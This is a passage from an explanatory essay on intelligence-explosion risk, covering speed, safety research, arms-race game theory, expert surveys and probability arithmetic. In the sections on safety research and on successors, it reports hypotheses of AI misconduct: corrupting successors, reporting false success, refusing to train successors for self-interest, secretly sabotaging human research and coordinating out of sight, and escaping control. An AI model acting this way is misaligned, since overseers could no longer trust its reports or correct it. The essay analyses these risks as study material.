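His evidence ends in November 2025, before AI took over much of the coding and some of the research at leading companies. But nobody has shown publicly that the feedback loop sustains itself, so his main observation still holds. It is evidence against confident predictions of a sudden takeover, but much weaker evidence against Carlsmith's argument, which requires AI that is better than people at important tasks. Ordinary progress over several decades could produce such AI without an explosion.

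### How speed affects survival

An explosion would still increase the danger, mainly by leaving less time to find faults. Suppose a flaw takes six months of use to show up. If a new generation of AI arrives every year, developers can find the flaw before they build the next one, but if a new generation arrives every month, six more will exist by the time they find it.

Those later generations may have the same flaw, because earlier ones helped to design, train and test them. Ord raises the worse possibility that a single AI with harmful aims could deliberately corrupt all its successors. Larger jumps between generations also give people less chance to learn from the problems of moderately powerful AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) similarly warns that a jump from human-level to vastly superhuman AI within days or weeks could make every existing safety measure obsolete.

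Faster progress also widens the gap between rivals. If one developer is three months ahead, its AI is about 1.4 times as efficient as its rival's when algorithmic efficiency doubles every six months, and eight times as efficient when it doubles every month. Ord thinks such gaps make it more likely that a single winner takes everything. Each side would then have more reason to cut corners, or to attack before the other's lead became decisive.

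Slower progress would give people more time to respond to these dangers but would not remove them, and it could also give more companies and governments time to build dangerous systems. Ord suggests several restrictions, including monthly limits on improvement and compulsory pauses at certain levels of ability. Developers' pauses so far and Amodei's call for a slower pace reflect the same concern about time.

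### Whether AI could speed up its own safety research

People who favour fast progress can reply that AI would speed up safety research too. If OpenAI could run 20 million artificial researchers, as Chan and colleagues estimate, it could assign a tenth of them, or two million, to look for faults, test safeguards and study what happens inside AI systems. Capable AI might also help people prevent pandemics or secure their computers.

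If AI made safety research and other AI research ten times as fast, legislators and voters would not speed up by as much. Ord expects the work that creates risks to speed up more than the work that reduces them. One likely reason is that a computer can often check whether new code runs faster, while nobody can easily check whether an AI will behave well once it is powerful enough to defeat its developers. Companies could partly make up for this by giving safety research a larger share of their chips.

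Conitzer has a more basic objection to leaving all safety research to AI. Building the AI that will do this research is the last safety work people do themselves, so they must get at least that part right. If the AI's aims are subtly wrong, it may pass the error on while reporting success. People could approve each step, but he doubts their approval would mean much. Judges may already defer to simple software that labels a defendant high-risk, and disagreeing with a superhuman AI would be much harder.

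At an October 2026 event run by FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, Conitzer joined a working group that tried to list the conditions under which self-improvement would be acceptable. The proposals ranged from fixing weaknesses in computer systems to preventing AI from taking over most of the universe with space probes. He thinks they differed so much because the participants imagined different outcomes. Some pictured a more powerful version of today's AI, others AI that controls factories and robots, and others AI whose thinking no human could follow. Safety research that suits one of these cases may be of little use in another.

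### Misuse and conflict between states

AI that obeys its users perfectly could still be dangerous, because some users want to cause harm. Safety research that makes AI more obedient doesn't address this and could help a dictator, who would no longer need the cooperation of soldiers and officials. An intelligence explosion would make the problem worse if attackers gained new abilities before anyone had built defences. However, misuse need not threaten all of humanity, because an attack could kill millions of people and still leave a civilisation that recovers.

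Rivalry could lead even well-meaning governments to take risks they would rather avoid. Conitzer analyses this as a game in which two players each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. Each player who starts gains 1, and each project does expected damage r to both players. If the damage from two projects adds together, a player who starts gets 1 − 2r if the other also starts and 1 − r if the other does not. A player who holds back gets −r if the other starts and 0 if neither does. Conitzer also considers the case where two projects are no more dangerous than one, for example because self-improvement is either always fatal or never fatal.

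| Expected damage r | If the damage adds up | If two projects are no more dangerous than one |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Both start, and both gain | Both start, and both gain |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | Both start, and both lose | Both start, and both gain |
| Above 1 | Neither starts | Both start or neither does, depending on what each expects of the other |

In the middle row, if damage adds up, the two sides face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by starting, whatever the other does, but both would do better if neither started. An agreement then needs inspections or penalties, since each side would gain by cheating. In the bottom right cell, each side would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same, so reliable information might be enough.

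The game assumes that both players know r and agree on it. In practice, a government that thinks the risk is small might start even if everyone else thinks it is enormous. The game also leaves out war, which might break out if one state expected another to gain a permanent advantage.

### Whether AI would refuse to build its successor

Salib argues that self-improvement is less likely than most people assume, because the arguments for fearing powerful AI also apply to AI. An AI that builds a more capable successor cannot be sure the successor will share its aims. If they conflict, the successor may take its resources or destroy it. (Salib uses words such as "fear" only to describe how such a system would act.)

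The argument builds on the older idea that an AI would try to keep its aims while improving its abilities. In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014), the physicist Max Tegmark discusses why, comparing the AI to a person offered an implant that would raise their IQ but make them want to kill their loved ones. The economist Joshua Gans developed a formal model in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), but it assumes that an AI can improve itself only by using other AIs with specialised goals.

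Salib argues that copying the original training goal into the successor would not solve the problem. The first AI may have learned a somewhat different goal from the one its developers rewarded, and the successor may learn yet another. For example, an AI trained to make paper clips might come to value bending metal, while its successor discovers that casting works better and comes to value casting. Even an exact copy could become a rival if each AI cares only about the paper clips it makes itself. Salib argues that modifying the original AI carries the same risk as building a separate successor, because the modified AI would want to keep its new goals.

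Whether an AI would hold back depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: recognising this danger, improving AI, and giving a successor the right aims. Salib expects them in that order, because most people can understand the danger, few can advance AI research, and nobody can yet reliably control an AI's aims. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time around human ability, at least if the AIs can influence it.

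That condition is the argument's main weakness as a reason to expect no intelligence explosion. At present, companies decide whether to train the next model. If an AI refused to help, its developers could retrain it, use another model or do more of the work themselves. An AI that expected them to replace it anyway might prefer to help, to influence its successor's aims. Salib accepts that people might go ahead, and could use tool-like AI that doesn't understand its own aims.

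An experiment by Conitzer shows that current AI readily does such work. He asked an AI to train the largest language model it could, and it did so from that single general instruction. When he asked it to improve the model, it tried many changes. The resulting model was far less capable than the AI that built it and posed no threat to that AI, so the experiment is only a weak test of Salib's prediction.

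Some improvements also carry little risk for the AI. Software that runs the same model more cheaply doesn't change the model's aims, and in the research equation, running more copies for the same money is enough to speed up research. Salib replies that large groups of copies can behave in unexpected ways, and that a much faster mind might develop new aims. But neither problem seems certain enough to make every AI refuse such improvements. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) adds that an AI with a built-in aversion to improving itself might find another way to get the same benefits.

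Salib also suggests that several AIs could agree to hold back more easily than humans can, perhaps by showing one another their code. They might also sabotage human research to prevent new rivals. This could stop an explosion, but AIs that secretly controlled what people could research would already have escaped human control. An AI could also become dangerous without improving itself. In Yudkowsky and Soares's book, a fictional AI called Sable threatens humanity before it has learned how to build a successor that shares its aims.

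Salib's argument is therefore a reason to think it less likely that an AI with its own long-term aims will start an intelligence explosion by secretly improving itself. It does little to rule out an explosion that companies start deliberately.

### What surveys of experts show

The largest body of expert opinion comes from the AI Impacts surveys. For one question in 2023, 1,321 researchers estimated the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Their median estimate was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is much higher because some respondents gave very large probabilities. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of researchers, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance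 to an outcome as bad as extinction.

The wording probably affected these answers. Salib cites a 2022 survey in which more than half of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to a similar catastrophe caused by "human inability to control" AI. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause such a catastrophe, so its probability should not exceed the total for all causes. The 2023 question also set no deadline and combined death with a permanent loss of power, so respondents who gave the same answer could have had very different futures in mind.

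Of the roughly 20,000 researchers invited to the 2023 survey, 2,778 (about 14%) took part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined. He objected that many questions assumed the perspective of people who already worry about extinction, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys and ran another in 2024, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust the method is.

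Other groups give very different answers. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's median answer to a similar question fell between 40% and 60%. People who attend such an event are more likely to be worried already, and the organisers had changed the question to ask about unimpeded AI development. AI researchers know more about how AI works, but building it gives them little practice at predicting how governments, companies and the public will respond.

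## How the premises combine into a probability

Someone who has an opinion on each premise still has to work out how likely the conclusion is. In 2011 the physicist Michael Nielsen suggested a simple way to do this on his blog. He split Vinge's argument into three claims:

- A: people build computers of at least human intelligence within 100 years.
- B: those computers rapidly and repeatedly increase their own intelligence, and soon far surpass people.
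- C: this transforms the world so much that the human era ends.

B requires A, and C requires B, so the probability of the singularity is

P(C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given B)

Nielsen asked what range of values a reasonable person might accept for each term, from a sceptic at the low end to an enthusiast at the high end. He did not argue for particular values.

| | Widest reasonable range | Moderate range |
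|---|---|---|
| P(A) | 10–90% | 20–80% |
| P(B given A) | 10–90% | 20–80% |
| P(C given B) | 20–90% | 30–80% |
| Product | 0.2–73% | about 1–51% |

Nielsen distrusted more extreme values because people tend to be overconfident. In a 1960 experiment, people who said they were 100% certain they could spell a word got it right only 80% of the time. He argued that putting the probability of human-level AI at 1% would require a deep insight into how thought works and how it differs from computing, which he believed nobody had. Putting it at 99% would ignore unknown obstacles and the chance of a major setback to civilisation. He concluded that anyone who dismisses the singularity outright should give a careful argument for doing so.

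One reader worried that this reasoning would give a substantial probability to any idea nobody understands. Nielsen replied that knowledge can justify a very high or very low probability. For example, a teapot orbiting Saturn is extremely unlikely because few spacecraft have gone there and their engineers would have noticed the extra weight.

Another reader, posting anonymously, objected that the answer depends on how many steps a person lists. If every step gets at most 90%, three steps allow a result of up to 73%, but eight allow only 43%. Nielsen answered that splitting a claim cannot change its probability, so the smaller steps have to multiply back to the original figure. If a sceptic adds four steps between building a human-level computer and letting it run freely, and gives each 50%, they imply a 94% chance that such a computer, once built, would be kept locked away, although almost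 no important technology has stayed locked away for long.

Both had a point. The formula is correct however many steps it has, but a rule that keeps each step between 10% and 90% gives different answers for different lists of steps. A useful check from Nielsen's reply is to multiply the probabilities of neighbouring steps together and ask whether the result is believable.

### Premises that depend on each other

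Multiplying the premises' probabilities gives the exact probability that all of them are true if each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true. The result can be badly wrong if a person judges each premise separately.

Suppose an argument has five premises, each with an 80% chance of being true. If they are independent, the chance that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If they are not independent, the chance can be anywhere from 0% to 80%, depending on how often they are false together. It is 80% if the premises are only ever false all at once, and 0% if no two are ever false together, because each is then false in a different 20% of cases, which leaves no case where all five are true.

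Premises often lie between these extremes because they share a cause. Suppose there is a 75% chance that a new method works. If it works, each premise has a 95% chance of being true, and if it doesn't, each has a 35% chance. Each premise still has an 80% chance overall, but the chance that all five are true is now 58%. As each premise turns out to be true, it becomes more likely that the method works, so the correct numbers to multiply are 80%, 88%, 92%, 94% and 95%.

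### Too many stages, or too good a story

Yudkowsky calls the misuse of such products the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example, described on the Alignment Forum page *multiple stage fallacy*, is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each, or less than 2% overall. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four stages, and prediction markets gave him a 75% chance of winning. Silver's figures implied 25%, because he had not allowed for the four successes being evidence of Trump's strength.

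One surprise does not prove that a forecast was wrong, since unlikely things happen, and Yudkowsky accepts that a low estimate in 2015 might have been reasonable. Silver himself blamed his failure to use a statistical model, according to Scientific American's *Are Statistics Still Useful in Politics?*

Yudkowsky identifies three faults in how people estimate a probability by multiplying stages. They don't adjust the later probabilities enough for the earlier stages having succeeded, they overlook other routes to the same outcome, and they prefer middling numbers. He thinks people who have read about overconfidence are especially at risk, because they hesitate to give any stage 95%. This counts against Nielsen's method, which caps every term at 90% to guard against overconfidence. Yudkowsky calls multiplying stages a "doomed methodology" and advises against it altogether.

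Jeff Kaufman thinks that goes too far. Yudkowsky had used Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work as another example. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Kaufman replies that his probabilities did assume success at the earlier stages. He adds that listing the stages makes people think about each one, and that businesses successfully use the same method to predict how many potential customers will buy. But a business can measure each stage on thousands of customers, and nobody has comparable data on the singularity.

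The most ambitious use of this method on AI timelines is *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023). They multiply the probabilities of ten steps, each conditional on the ones before, and get 0.4%. They admit that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", but say they conditioned properly and left out no parallel routes. Their target is much more demanding than AI that can do research, because it includes cheap robots and AI that can do nearly all human work.

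Even so, it is hard to tell whether they adjusted the later steps enough. They give a 16% chance that running such AI will cost less than $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person, and then a 46% chance that manufacturers can make enough chips. Both steps depend on how much computing the AI needs. AI that cheap to run would probably need little computing and therefore fewer chips, so the second probability should be higher when the first step is assumed to have happened.

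People also make the opposite mistake, accepting a series of events because each step sounds likely. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. A second group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would also break off. Two events can't be more likely together than one of them alone, but the second group gave higher estimates because the invasion made a break in relations seem more plausible.

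Stories about AI carry the same risk. If the two-day nanotechnology scenario that Kelly mocked has ten steps, and each has a 90% chance of succeeding if the earlier ones succeed, the whole scenario has only a 35% chance. Tim van Gelder's blog post *the multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (2016) suggests that Yudkowsky's analysis may help explain why people fail to multiply the probabilities. In everyday life, success at one stage often makes success at the next more likely, so people may expect this even when the stages are independent.

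How an argument is divided into premises can raise or lower the probability it produces. The blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog gave five stages on the way to an AI catastrophe probabilities of 90%, 30%, 30%, 40% and 80%, which multiply to 2.6%. A critic replies in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* that the same method can make catastrophe look likely. A seemingly reasonable 99% chance of surviving each of the next hundred years implies a 63% chance of catastrophe. Carlsmith adds that an argument with very few premises can hide how many things have to go right. Nielsen's claim B, for example, combines getting far more research done, having enough improvements to AI left to find, and finding them fast.

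### Which premises rise and fall together

Evidence that AI does research well makes several premises more likely at once. If expert reviewers began to accept papers written by agents like those Kirgis and colleagues tested, research-capable AI would look closer. People would also have fewer essential tasks left to do, so a large AI workforce would get more research done. The judgement needed for such papers might also help AI find improvements to itself and choose physical experiments more likely to succeed.

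Researchers who model the risks of AI can use a Bayesian network for this. It is a diagram of causes and effects in which the probability of each event depends on the events that influence it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) contrasts such networks with simpler models that often treat the variables as independent. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models ransomware attacks, using AI's scores on hacking tests to estimate how AI affects the steps of an attack. A higher score can make several steps more likely to succeed at once, which accounts for some of the correlation between them.

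A network for the singularity view could use AI's research ability in the same way. It would make the assumptions easier to see, but people would still have to guess most of the probabilities, and larger networks need many more of them.

If AI can speed up the search for discoveries, rapid technological change becomes more likely, but survival may become less likely because people have less time to correct failures. Carlsmith adds that faster progress causes more upheaval. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect advanced AI to raise the risk of war and engineered pandemics. They also expect it to prompt much more regulation, which could make an explosion less likely and survival more likely.

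An average estimate of survival is the wrong number to use in a calculation about an intelligence explosion. Carlsmith's figures cover all the ways power-seeking AI could arise by 2070, including slow ones.

Some outcomes can also happen without one of the steps in the main chain, so the probabilities of the separate routes have to be added. For existential risk, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds the probability of a permanent loss that follows a specific catastrophe to the probability of one that happens without such a catastrophe, for example because people gradually lose power. Rapid technological progress could also come from many copies of an AI that never becomes far more intelligent than humans. When a reader pointed this out, Nielsen agreed that such a world would be remarkable, but his formula leaves this route out because his claim C requires B.

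### Three illustrative calculations

The numbers in this example illustrate how the three conclusions are related. They are not a forecast, and a reader can replace any of them.

Suppose there is an 80% chance that people build research-capable AI within twenty years. If they do, suppose there is an 80% chance that it gets far more research done than people do. The chance of both is then 64%. That 64% splits into cases with a software explosion and cases without one. The cases without one include a huge workforce of AIs that never improve much, and an explosion that needs better chips. "Rapid" progress here means a century of technological progress in a decade.

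| | AI software explodes | AI software does not explode |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this, given far more research | 40% | 60% |
| Chance so far | 25.6% | 38.4% |
| Chance that enough physical discoveries remain and come fast enough | 50% | 20% |
| Chance so far | 12.8% | 7.7% |
| Chance that people survive and share in the gains | 70% | 85% |
| Chance of the whole route | 9.0% | 6.5% |

The three conclusions then have these probabilities:

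- **An explosion in AI software:** 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.4, or about 26%.
- **A rapid advance of all technology:** 12.8% with a software explosion plus 7.7% without one, or about 20%.
- **A future in which people benefit from that advance:** 9.0% plus 6.5%, or about 15%.

The 40% chance of an explosion is a guess, since even Tadepalli's simulations do not give a probability. Changing it to 10% would lower the overall chance of a software explosion to about 6%, and changing it to 80% would raise it to about 51%. Over the same range, the chance of a rapid advance of all technology rises only from 15% to 28%, because such an advance can also happen without a software explosion. So someone can be very unsure about an explosion but much less unsure about rapid progress.

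Good evidence that AI can do research would change the probabilities of several premises together. If it raised the first two from 80% to 90% and the chance of an explosion given both from 40% to 60%, the overall probability of a software explosion would rise from 26% to 49%. Updating only the first premise would raise the overall probability to 29%.

Now suppose instead that AI after an explosion is much better at making physical discoveries, so that the 50% in the table becomes 80%. The chance of a rapid advance rises from 20% to 28%. If the chance that people survive and share in the gains stays at 70%, the chance of a future in which people benefit rises from 15% to 21%. If the extra speed lowers the chance that they survive and share in the gains to 45%, the chance of such a future rises only to about 16%.
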